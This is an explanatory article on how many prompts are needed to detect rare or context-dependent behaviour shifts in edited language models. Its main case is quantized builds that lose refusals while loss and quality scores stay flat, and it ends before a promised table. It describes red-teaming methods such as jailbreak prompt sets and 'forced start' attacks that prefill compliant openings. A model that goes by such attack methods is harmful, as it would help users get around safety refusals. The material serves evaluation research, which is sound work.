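# How many prompts it takes to detect a rare or context-dependent change in a language model's behaviour

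## What an output-based screen compares, and what makes a shift rare

A language model replies to a prompt one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that its weights determine. Developers often change a model after they have tested it. They may quantize it (store its weights in fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware), fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), steer it (add a fixed vector to its internal activations), or replace it with an updated version. Any of these edits can change behaviour unintentionally, and repeating every test after every edit takes a lot of work. It is less work to give the same prompts to the model before and after the edit and look for differences in the replies.

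An output-based screen compares two models using only their replies or token probabilities. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes two parties who would want one. A company keeps fine-tuning a model that it has already evaluated, and a regulator has certified a model that it can now reach only through an API, the interface through which customers send requests. For both, a result of "no difference found" is hard to interpret, because the model may be unchanged or may have changed only in situations that none of the prompts covered. So a screen also needs an estimate of how large a shift it would probably have caught with its budget of prompts and replies.

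### Prompts, replies and a judge

Let P be the original model and Q the edited model, so that P(y|x) is the probability that the original gives reply y to prompt x. The tester draws prompts from a distribution such as customer traffic, a benchmark or a list of harmful requests. Both models answer each prompt, and a judge (a person, a rule or another language model) labels each reply, for example as a refusal or compliance.

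The affected share, π, is the fraction of prompts on which the two models behave differently. It depends on both the edit and the prompt distribution. The same edit could have a π of 0.1% in customer traffic and 20% on a list of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The two models' replies to an affected prompt may still get the same label. The visible-change probability, d, is the chance that one pair of replies to an affected prompt gets different labels. The chance that a randomly drawn prompt produces a visible change is therefore πd. If π is 1% and d is 0.5, a screen of 100 prompts will produce an average of 0.5 visible changes.

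An output-based screen relies on a judge to score replies, and judges make mistakes. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared a language-model judge with human labels on three small chat models and found agreement on 78%, 81% and 90% of replies. For one of the models, the judge counted 21.1% of replies as harmful, while the human labels gave 38.3%, largely because the judge and the human labellers treated cut-off replies differently. Simple scoring rules are no more reliable. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that changing only the filter that extracts the final answer from a reply raised one model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 0.232 to 0.566, although the model's output was identical. Both models in a screen therefore need the same judge with the same settings, and even then the screen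 measures a shift in behaviour as judged, which may differ from the shift in actual behaviour.

### How labels can change while the rate stays put

Here is a worked example with invented counts. Two models each answer the same 100 prompts once.

| | Q refuses | Q complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P refuses** | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| **P complies** | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Both models refuse 40 of the 100 prompts, so the net shift, Δ, which is the difference between the two models in the rate of a behaviour, is zero. But 12 prompts changed label, six in each direction, so churn, c, which is the share of prompts whose label differs, is 12%. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced the term "flips" for such changes between right and wrong answers. Flips can be common even when the score stays the same. In one pair of models that Singh examined, 17.17% of the answers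 went from right to wrong and 17.17% went from wrong to right.

A tester who worries about lost refusals can check whether the 12 changes lean that way by using the test that Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted from a 1947 method of the statistician Quinn McNemar. The test ignores the 88 prompts on which the labels agree. If the edit is equally likely to remove a refusal or add one, each of the 12 changes has a 50% chance of being a lost refusal, and ten or more will be lost refusals 1.9% of the time. Nine or more will be 7.3% of the time, which exceeds the customary limit of 5%, so the tester sets the alarm at ten. The false-alarm rate, which is the probability of an alarm when there is no shift, is then 1.9%.

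Power is the probability of an alarm when a shift of a stated size exists. Suppose the edit turns three refusals into compliance for every new refusal it creates. At 12% churn, the refusal rate falls by six percentage points, from 40% to 34%. With 12 changed labels, ten or more will be lost refusals, enough to trigger an alarm, only 39% of the time. A screen of this size would therefore miss the six-point fall 61% of the time, and the tester would then report that refusals had not significantly changed.

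Pairing the prompts still helps considerably. For the table above, the standard error of Δ is about 3.5 points with pairing and about 6.9 if the tester treats the two sets of answers as unrelated samples. Kübler and colleagues put the penalty for ignoring the pairs at a factor of about 2.2 in typical comparisons of compressed models.

What counts as a false alarm depends on how the tester defines "no shift". Kübler and colleagues define it as equal accuracy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, define it as the two models giving every reply with the same probability, so flagging a harmless change of wording counts as a correct detection. Richter and colleagues let the tester set a tolerance, and differences below it should not raise an alarm.

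### Ordinary differences and the null build

Some labels differ even when a model is compared with itself. If a model refuses a prompt with probability p, two independently sampled replies will get different labels with probability 2p(1−p), which is one half when p is one half. Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most likely token, removes this sampling variation but leaves other sources of variation. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, asked two models a fixed set of 2,400 questions and changed only how the models were run. They restarted the server, swapped the serving software, changed how many requests ran together, or switched to a different implementation of the same arithmetic. Between 0 and 0.92% of the answers changed, depending on which of these they changed.

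A tester therefore needs a null build, a variant of the original that should behave the same, to learn how much difference is ordinary. Kaya used an 8-bit build. The judge labelled its outputs differently from the original's on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, depending on the model, but the rate of harmful output changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, which is within sampling error.

The choice of null build affects how strict the screen is. Blagojevich and Sunderland had predicted that one 8-bit format, FP8, would be indistinguishable from a server restart, but the prediction failed. In the smaller of their models, FP8 changed 2.12% of the answers, while restarting the FP8 server changed 0.21%. A restart measures the variation that occurs without any edit. An 8-bit build also includes the effect of an edit that the tester presumes harmless, so a screen calibrated on it will tolerate more change.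 That seems right for someone asking whether a 4-bit build is worse than an accepted 8-bit one, but too lenient for someone who wants to know whether anything changed.

### Reading probabilities and reading text

Labels throw away most of what a reply contains. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models' whole distributions of replies. For one prompt x it is

KL(P||Q) at x = Σ P(y|x) · log[ P(y|x) / Q(y|x) ],

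where the sum runs over all possible replies y. It is zero only if both models give every reply the same probability, and it is large when Q makes unlikely what P often writes. What people usually report is its average over a set of prompts.

Averaging across prompts can hide a rare shift. Suppose there are only two possible replies, a refusal and a compliant answer, and an edit lowers the chance of refusal on one prompt from 99% to 90%. Compliance becomes ten times as likely, and the divergence on that prompt is 0.071 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give). If the other 99 prompts in the set are unaffected, the average divergence is 0.0007 nats. Some other summaries of the same distributions show rare shifts more clearly.

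Nobody can compute the sum exactly for real replies, because the number of possible replies is unlimited. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the usual way to estimate it. The tester samples replies from P, looks up the probability of each under both models, and averages the logarithm of the ratio. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative although the true divergence never is. The paper's improved version computes the divergence exactly at each token position along the sampled replies, which never increases the noise and substantially reduced it in the paper's experiments.

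In reports on compressed models, "KL" usually means a different quantity, a KL averaged over the tokens of a fixed text. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models with their originals. Within one model and one collection of text, the share of positions at which the most likely token changed grew roughly as the square root of KL. The factor linking the two varied fourfold across models and collections, so a KL of 0.01 can correspond to quite different amounts of changed output on encyclopedia text and on mathematics problems.

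All of these quantities require token probabilities, which are available to anyone who has the weights of both models but often not to outsiders. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, return token probabilities on request, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

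Token probabilities, where available, are very sensitive to changes in a model. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" as a prompt, asked for one token of reply, and compared the log probabilities averaged over ten requests to each model. Averaging is necessary because the values fluctuate between identical requests. This was enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. A tester who sees only text has to infer the distribution from repeated samples, although there are shortcuts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts where several tokens tie for most likely. At the lowest sampling temperature, only the tied tokens can appear, so a token that one model produces and the other never does points to a change.

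However, a test this sensitive shows only whether the model has changed. The letter "x" works as a prompt because most edits disturb all of the weights, and so slightly change nearly every distribution. That is enough for a customer who suspects that a provider has quietly swapped the model. A developer who made the edit already knows that Q differs from P, and wants to know whether Q refuses, lies or miscalculates more often on some prompts. Probabilities help that developer detect changes in rare replies. If the chance that a reply opens with "Sure" has risen from 0.1% to 1%, comparing the two models' probabilities shows the increase immediately, whereas someone reading text would need hundreds of replies to see the word at all.

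### Three ways for a shift to be rare

Most success rates in this literature are for edits that affect a model's replies to nearly every prompt. Gao and colleagues report a median power of 77.4% for detecting quantized and watermarked models from about ten replies to each of 25 prompts. Richter and colleagues removed models' safety training and detected almost 80% of even the mildest cases, using at most 2,000 samples per test. Neither figure applies to a shift that does not show up on most prompts.

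A shift can be rare because it affects only a few prompts, which share no feature that the tester could have named beforehand. Blagojevich and Sunderland compared a 4-bit build of a 27-billion-parameter model with its original on 31,275 public questions, and 436 answers (1.4%) got worse. Faults in serving can affect an even smaller share. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing bug at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. The bug did not change the model itself and affected requests regardless of their wording, but the figure gives a rough idea of how rare a shift can be. Anthropic admitted, in a passage that Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, that its evaluations did not capture the degradation users reported from this bug and two others.

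Other shifts appear only in a particular context, such as a certain system prompt, language or trigger phrase. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins in metaphors partly to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. If both percentages describe the same responses, these figures imply that mentions were about 78 times as frequent under "Nerdy" as elsewhere. A tester who knew of the link could switch the personality on and see the habit quickly, while one who didn't would meet the personality in one response out of 40.

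Finally, a change may affect any prompt, but only in a small share of its replies. For example, an edited model might answer every question about drug doses correctly in 499 replies out of 500 and misplace the decimal point in the other. Greedy decoding could hide this completely because, as Gao and colleagues note, it checks only the most likely token at each step.

Whether a tester needs more prompts or more replies depends on how the shift is rare. If it affects only scattered prompts or certain contexts, the tester needs more prompts, or better-chosen ones, because repeating an unaffected prompt reveals nothing. If it is spread thinly over replies, the tester needs more replies, which means more replies per prompt once the relevant prompts run out. Suppose one model always fails on 0.2% of prompts, and another fails in 0.2% of its replies to every prompt. With one reply to each of 1,000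 prompts, the tester would see two failures on average from either model. Ten replies to each of 100 prompts would also produce two failures on average, but for the first model about four in five such screens would contain no failures, and the rest would contain ten or more. The tester can find out which model they have by repeating a failed prompt twenty or thirty times.

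## Cases where average checks stayed flat while refusals changed

Developers usually check a compressed model by its benchmark score, or by how well it predicts some reference text. Both are averages, which can hold steady while individual replies change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) showed this for quantized models, whose answers often flipped while their accuracy hardly moved. The paper recommended also reporting a measure of distance from the original model, and found that KL divergence correlated well with flips. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) found the same pattern in reward models, which score replies to help train other models. One 4-bit build reversed 3.99% of the original model's choices between two replies, while its accuracy changed by 0.03 points.

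When some answers flip from right to wrong and about as many flip from wrong to right, a user still gets about as many right answers as before. It would matter more if refusals shifted in one direction while the usual checks stayed flat, and several studies from 2026 found such cases.

### Two prompt settings, two different shifts

Kaya compared three chat models of three to four billion parameters with their 8-bit and 4-bit builds, and fixed the main tests before collecting the data for them. In the "forced start" setting, each model received 562 harmful requests, each followed by the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, to see whether it would continue. Kaya took these openings from a copy of the same model, altered to stop it refusing. In the "free start" setting, each model received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote its own opening. A judge model then decided whether each reply did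 what the prompt asked. The shifts below are percentage-point changes in this compliance rate.

| Model | 8-bit churn, forced | 8-bit shift, forced | 4-bit churn, forced | 4-bit shift, forced | 4-bit shift, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 | +3.8 |

The 8-bit columns show that a single changed label means little. Decoding was greedy, and when Kaya regenerated 100 replies from each of two unedited models, every reply matched the first run. The 8-bit builds, which served as null builds, reproduced only 7% to 35% of their originals' replies token for token, yet none of their net shifts was significant. Kaya's explanation is that many forced-start replies are close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so a tiny disturbance changes an early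 token, after which the model may either comply or refuse.

At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had almost the same churn under the forced start. In Qwen2.5-3B, 68 prompts turned harmful and 33 turned harmless, while in Llama-3.2-3B the changes in the two directions cancelled out.

On the jailbreak prompts, the model that shifted was Llama-3.2-3B. The original complied with 45.0% of them and the 4-bit build with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). Of the 67 prompts whose label changed, the 4-bit build stopped complying with 54 and started complying with 13. If changes were equally likely in both directions, a split that uneven would occur about once in two million tries. The 8-bit build showed no such drop.

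The 4-bit Llama also refused more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, against 9.5% for the original), so calling it safer would be a mistake. This comparison was exploratory and used 210 prompts. The model's refusal rate on plainly worded safe requests barely changed.

Testing with only the forced start would have missed the change in the Llama build, and testing with only the jailbreak prompts would have missed the change in the Qwen2.5-3B build. More prompts of the same kind would not have helped much. For Llama-3.2-3B under the forced start, the 90% interval for the shift runs from −3.0 to +3.0 points, which excludes a ten-point drop. Kaya also tried the jailbreak prompts with replies already started with "Sure, here is", and Llama's shift was only −1.3 points, which was not significant. The shift evidently depends on the model writing its own opening.

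The size of these shifts is less certain than their direction. Kaya first noticed the free-start effects on a separate set of 200 prompts, where Llama-3.2-3B's drop was 14.5 points and Qwen3-4B's compliance rose by 10.0. On the held-out prompts, Llama's drop shrank to 10.3 points and Qwen3-4B's rise shrank to 3.8, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Effects chosen because they look large usually shrink when retested. The shifts also depend on who labels the replies. Kaya alone labelled 400 pairs of forced-start replies by hand, and those labels put Qwen2.5-3B's shift at 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4), about three times the judge's figure. Where no human labels exist, including the whole free-start test, the results depend on a judge that missed a good deal of harm wherever Kaya could check it.

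### Loss and refusal moved separately

Kaya used loss as a stand-in for an ordinary quality check. Loss here is the average negative log probability per token that a build gives to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts, so a higher loss means the build gives those replies a lower probability. The Llama rows below are for the free start and the Qwen rows are for the forced start. AWQ and MXFP4 are two other 4-bit formats.

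| Build | Rise in loss (nats per token) | Change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, half the rounding error | 0.005 | −5.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, default 4-bit | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, default 4-bit | 0.144 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 | 0.265 | −0.7 |

The build with the largest loss in the table showed no shift in behaviour, while the two Llama builds with almost equal losses behaved quite differently from each other. Kaya made the build in the first row, which is not a format that anyone ships, by moving the original weights halfway to the 4-bit weights. Its loss rose by 0.005 nats, which increases perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by half a percent. Few people would investigate a rise that small, but compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points, with an interval of 2.2 to 9.2.

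In Kaya's builds, halving the error cut the rise in loss to about an eighth but the behavioural shift only to about half. Felicio gives a general reason to expect something like this. A small disturbance of size ε moves the gap between a model's two most likely tokens in proportion to ε, while KL can grow only as ε². The loss in Kaya's builds grew even faster than that. So as edits get smaller, these average measures shrink towards zero faster than the behaviour returns to normal.

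Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Six controls shuffled the rounding error or replaced it with random noise, and in Llama-3.2-3B their average effect was −1.1 points, with an interval that includes zero. Reversing the sign of the real error gave +3.7 points, and doubling it gave −17.8. Kaya concludes that each shift comes from the particular rounding error. That seems right on average, but the six controls ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, so a random disturbance can apparently also move refusals by several points. The controls' standard deviation is about 5 points (calculated from the six values), which puts the real build less than two standard deviations from their mean. Whichever explanation is right, someone running a screen can't use the number of bits or the loss to predict which build has shifted.

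### Fifty-one builds and a quality screen

Many teams check a compressed model's text quality first and run safety tests only if something looks wrong. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this practice on 51 combinations of model and compression format, using six models of up to about seven billion parameters. The study ran 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts on each combination. The quality scores measured how closely an answer matched a reference answer in meaning (BERTScore) or in word sequences (ROUGE-L), and how coherent the text was.

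In nine of the 51 combinations, quality fell by no more than two points, and in some it rose, while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 builds that used AWQ or GPTQ, 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded weights. None of the llama.cpp formats of four to eight bits changed judged refusal by more than 2.73 points in any model. Kaya also found no shift in either of the two models tested with llama.cpp's 4-bit format.

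The smallest of the nine drops is 12.27 points. Kadadekar does not state how many prompts the refusal rates are based on, but it is almost certainly 220, because every listed drop is a whole number of 220ths (12.27% is 27/220). The paper also does not give the number of labels that changed in each direction, which affects the width of the 95% interval. If 27 prompts lost a refusal and none gained one, the interval is 7.9 to 16.6 points. If pairing the results by prompt did not reduce the error at all and about half the prompts were refused, it is 3.0 to 21.5 points. Sampling error cannot account for the result even in the second case, because chance alone would produce a drop this large in only about 0.2 of the 45 compressed builds, and Kadadekar found nine.

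The scoring method might account for some of the drop in refusals. For the Q3_K_S format, the paper lists a drop of 13.64 points in one model, yet it gives 8.18 points as the largest change in judged refusal for any model in that format. The listed drops therefore cannot all come from the judge's scores. They probably come from matching refusal phrases, which Kadadekar also did, and errors in phrase matching can look exactly like lost refusals. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) shows algebraically that a detector that misses the same share of refusals before and after an edit can shrink a real change but cannot create a false one, whereas a detector whose error rate changes with the edit can do both. In an invented example, both models refuse 90% of requests, but the detector catches 80% of the original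 model's refusals and only 60% of the edited model's, because the wording has changed. The measured refusal rate drops from 72% to 54% although the true rate is the same.

Kadadekar's own data give some reason to worry about this, because the builds that lost the most refusals also opened their refusals in more varied ways, and phrase lists are worst at catching unfamiliar openings. Abbas and colleagues found that at 4 bits, a keyword detector recorded an average 4.7-point fall in refusal across eight small models, while harmful compliance, calibrated against human labels, rose by 2.6 points. One of their models was a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, apparently the same model whose refusals fell by 62 and 68 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds. In the different 4-bit format that Abbas and colleagues used, its refusal rate on 520 harmful requests changed by 0.4 points.

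It is also odd that this Llama's BERTScore rose by more than eight points in both builds, since rounding a model's weights rarely improves its writing. Some difference in how the two versions were run, such as prompt formatting, could have changed both quality and refusal.

However, Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies as a second judge. No human labelled any of them, but Sonnet agreed with the first judge on 91.1% of the refusal labels. With its labels, all nine combinations stayed in the same category, as did a tenth that narrowly missed the quality limit. The judge-scored changes are also large, reaching 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. So the large collapses probably happened in the builds as Kadadekar ran them, but the smaller drops and the exact sizes are less reliable.

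Both studies have a single author and use small models. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested 11 models of up to 72 billion parameters and checked their judge against human labels. They compressed the key–value cache, which holds a model's intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and left the weights unchanged. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity was 1.03 times its original value, but the model complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. By contrast, a Llama 3.1 model with a 3-bit cache lost only 1.7% of its refusals, even though its perplexity was badly degraded, at 31.0. Xu and colleagues count lost refusals without subtracting new ones, so their figures don't separate a net fall in refusals from changes in both directions, although a simulated 8-bit cache changed only 0.2% of refusals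 in one model they tested.

### Which replies change, and in which direction

In August 2026, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama studied which decisions low-bit quantization changes. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) summarises their account, which is based on the margin, the amount by which a model prefers its first choice to its second. In this account, quantization changes a margin m to roughly c·m + b, where c is usually below one. They used the fitted line to predict how often decisions flip in 16 language models. With invented values of c = 0.9 and b = −0.3, a margin of 0.2 becomes −0.12 and the decision flips, while a margin of 5 becomes 4.2 and the decision stays the same.

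*Sirius-Tiamat* tried the same fit on a much smaller model that picks one option in a single pass. The line was fitted on half of 1,494 synthetic items and predicted the flip rate of the other half to within 1.3 points at every bit width. The original margin alone predicted well which items would flip.

Margins also explain why refusal sometimes survives quantization. In *QuantiBias* (2026), models kept refusing overtly harmful requests as precision fell, while biased statements in open-ended text became more common. The paper attributes the intact refusals to wide margins learned in training. If quantization acts like random noise with standard deviation σ, a decision with margin m flips with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. This probability is 31% for a margin of 0.5σ and 0.13% for a margin of 3σ.

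Margins mostly predict churn. A margin measured from whichever option the original model preferred shrinks for refusals and compliant replies alike, so a narrow margin means a prompt is likely to flip but doesn't indicate whether refusals will rise or fall overall. In Kaya's forced-start test, two models had equal churn at 4 bits, but only one had a net shift. To find the direction, a tester still has to run both the original and the changed model and count refusals.

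### Would a KL check have caught these shifts?

The checks that stayed flat in Kadadekar's work were text-quality scores, Xu and colleagues compared refusals with perplexity, and Kaya used loss. None of these measures is KL divergence, so the results do not show that KL divergence fails to detect lost refusals.

Kaya's measure is similar to KL. The average rise in loss is the standard estimate of forward KL per token when the replies are sampled at random from the original model. But these replies were greedy, so they contain only the original's preferred tokens. The edited model may give some of those tokens more probability and others less, so the changes partly cancel and the true KL could be much larger than 0.005 nats.

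Felicio's 4-bit builds, made by plain rounding, had a median KL of 0.108 nats per token. Assuming that Llama-3.2-3B is typical and that KL grows with the square of the error, a build with half the error would have a KL of about 0.027. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) found that six models kept their baseline accuracy as long as KL stayed below 0.01. A limit of 0.01 might therefore have ruled out the build with half the error. It would also have ruled out the typical 4-bit build, whether or not its refusals had changed. Felicio cites a 2026 study by Nikolić and colleagues which found that KL tracks how much two models disagree but not in which direction, so a high value would not show whether refusals had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

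The shifts in these studies were also large on the prompts that revealed them. For the 4-bit Llama, labels changed on 16.8% of Kaya's jailbreak prompts. The change would be rare in ordinary traffic, though. If one request in 1,000 were a jailbreak of this kind (an assumed figure), about one request in 6,000 would show the change.

### Faults that reached only part of the traffic

The best-documented shifts that were rare in live use came from faults in serving. The routing bug in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests started going to servers configured for a much longer context window. Users complained from early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16%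 in the worst hour two days later. Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September.

The faulty requests were concentrated among certain users and platforms. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-ups sent there too. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted, while on Google's cloud platform fewer than 0.0004% of requests were affected at any point. A tester who ran every prompt in one session, or used a platform where misrouting was rare, could easily have seen no bad replies.

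Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The other sometimes discarded the most likely token, depending on things like how many requests a server was handling together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic blames noisy evaluations for the delay in finding the bugs, and adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A reply that goes wrong in the middle and then recovers will pass an evaluation that scores only the final answer. The bugs lowered the quality of replies in general, and Anthropic reports nothing about refusals in its postmortem.

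Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes to its coding product, each of which affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. One introduced a bug that appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. After that, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. Another change was an instruction to keep replies short, which went through several weeks of internal testing without any evaluation getting worse. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it.

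## How many random prompts are needed

The routing bug in Anthropic's postmortem initially affected 0.8% of requests. Someone checking requests at random, one per user, would have needed to check 373 for a 95% chance of including a misrouted one. The same calculation gives the minimum number of prompts for any test that samples them at random.

### The chance of seeing a single change

Suppose for now that there is no noise, so labels differ only on affected prompts. A randomly drawn prompt then shows a visible change with probability πd. The chance that n independently drawn prompts all fail to show one is (1 − πd)^n, so

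chance of at least one visible change = 1 − (1 − πd)^n.

For this probability to be 95%, n has to be ln(0.05) / ln(1 − πd). When πd is small, n is close to 3/(πd), because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − x) is about −x for small x. The table gives the exact values.

| Affected share, π | Prompts for 95%, d = 1 | Prompts for 95%, d = 0.5 | Chance that 500 prompts show a change, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
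| 10% | 29 | 59 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 | 4.9% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 599,145 | 0.5% |

The last column uses 500 prompts because the safety sets in the studies above are about that size (562 in Kaya's forced-start test, 468 in Kadadekar's). A set of that size will almost certainly include an affected prompt if the shift affects 1% of prompts, but probably won't if it affects 0.1%. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives 2,996 prompts for a π of 0.1%, one more than the table, because the paper uses the approximation.

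If n random prompts show no change, the tester can be 95% confident that πd is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 prompts with no change, a visible change could still occur on about one prompt in 1,000. A service that handles a million similar requests a day (an assumed figure) could then give about 1,000 changed replies daily. To get a limit on π alone, the tester has to assume a value for d. If only half of the reply pairs on affected prompts get different labels, π could be as high as 0.2% in this example.

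These calculations assume that the prompts are drawn independently from the distribution that matters, which is often untrue of test sets. Suppose a tester fills 300 templates with ten topics each to make 3,000 prompts, and an edit affects 0.1% of templates, whatever the topic. The chance of including an affected template is then 1 − 0.999^300, or 26%, compared with 95% for 3,000 independent prompts. Requests from a single user during Anthropic's routing bug were dependent in the same way.

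### A limit that applies to every test

Counting changed labels is a crude method, and a tester might hope that a better statistic would need fewer prompts. For a shift confined to certain prompts, there is a limit that no statistic can beat. If the two models behave identically on all other prompts, then a test on n random prompts with a false-alarm rate of at most α satisfies

power ≤ α + 1 − (1 − π)^n.

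The proof compares two cases: the edited model behaves like the original on every prompt, or it behaves differently on a share π of prompts. The tester draws n prompts the same way in both cases, so the chance of drawing at least one prompt in that share is 1 − (1 − π)^n in both. If the sample contains no prompts in that share, everything the tester can observe (replies, labels, token probabilities) has the same distribution in both cases.

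Now split the alarms in the second situation into two groups:

- Alarms when the sample contains no affected prompt. These are exactly as likely as in the first situation, where every alarm is false, so their probability is at most α.
- Alarms when the sample contains an affected prompt. Their probability is at most the chance of drawing one, 1 − (1 − π)^n.

The limit is the sum of the two. With 500 prompts, a π of 0.1% and an α of 5%, it is 0.05 + 0.394, or about 44%. Five of those percentage points come from alarms that could have gone off without any shift. To reach 80% power at the same π and α, a test needs at least 1,386 prompts, however good its statistic is. The number of replies per prompt does not appear in the formula, so asking each of the 500 prompts a thousand times would not raise the limit.

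Srivastava reaches the same result using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For a single random prompt, the distance between the two situations is at most π. Srivastava then pairs the two situations so that their outputs differ as rarely as possible, which shows that the distance after n prompts is at most 1 − (1 − π)^n. A test's power can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most this distance.

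The paper also considers a tester who picks each prompt after seeing the replies to the earlier ones. In its construction, a hash function scatters the affected prompts so irregularly that earlier replies don't help the tester choose the next prompt. The chance of finding an affected prompt in n tries is then at most nπ, which is 50% for the example above, so choosing prompts adaptively hardly helps. This is a worst case, though. Quantization mostly flips decisions that were already close, so a tester can raise π by looking for prompts where the model's decision is close.

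The limit also depends on the assumption that the models behave identically on all other prompts. A test that reads token probabilities can often detect an edit from almost any prompt, as Chauvin and colleagues did with the letter "x". The limit does not rule this out, because it applies when the tester wants to know about a behaviour, such as lost refusals, and the other prompts carry no information about it. If small changes in probability on ordinary prompts did predict lost refusals, a tester could do better than the limit. Kaya's results are discouraging, since loss on harmless replies did not predict which builds had shifted.

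### What churn adds

When noise can also change labels, one changed label is only weak evidence of a shift. Kübler and colleagues ran the same benchmark command twice on the same eight-billion-parameter model, and 1.31% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Switching the serving software or the hardware, which in theory should also have had no effect, flipped up to 2.8% of the answers. For quantized versions of the model, the figure was between 4% and 13%. In a set of 3,000 prompts, a rate of 1.31% is 39 changed labels, and a shift with a π of 0.1% would add about three.

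A tester therefore has to look for an imbalance among the changes. Each prompt scores +1 if the edit removes a refusal, −1 if it adds one and 0 if the label stays the same. The average score is the net shift, Δ. The average squared score is the churn, c, so the variance of a single score is c − Δ², which is close to c when the shift is small. The standard error of the average over n prompts is therefore about √(c/n).

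A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the measured shift is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, which makes 2.80 in all. So Δ must equal 2.80 × √(c/n), and solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.85 × c / Δ².

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, derives the same formula and traces it to earlier work on McNemar's test. Kotawala checked the formula by resampling real leaderboard data for three pairs of models, using the number of questions it prescribed. The test detected the difference at a rate within three percentage points of the intended 80%. A tester who cares only about lost refusals can use a one-sided test, which reduces the 7.85 in the formula to 6.18.

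Suppose Δ is 0.1%. If every disagreement comes from the shift, c is also 0.1% and the formula gives about 7,850 prompts. If c is 10%, it gives about 785,000, because the tester has to detect the same shift when disagreements are a hundred times as common.

Multiplying both sides of the formula by c gives the number of disagreements needed, 7.85 × (c/Δ)². For a given shift, higher churn brings the split of disagreements closer to even, so a tester needs more of them to detect the shift. At 10% churn and a shift of 0.1%, the disagreements split 50.5% to 49.5%, and distinguishing that from an even split takes about 78,500 of them. For a split of 75% to 25%, the formula gives 31. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, calculated the exact power of the same test for its refusal questions and arrived at about 30. *Qistas* had raised the number of prompt pairs from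 30 to 50, but 50 pairs produce 30 disagreements only if 60% of them disagree.

The next table applies the formula to three churn rates that Kübler and colleagues measured on the eight-billion-parameter model. These rates cover changes between right and wrong answers, and churn in refusals may differ.

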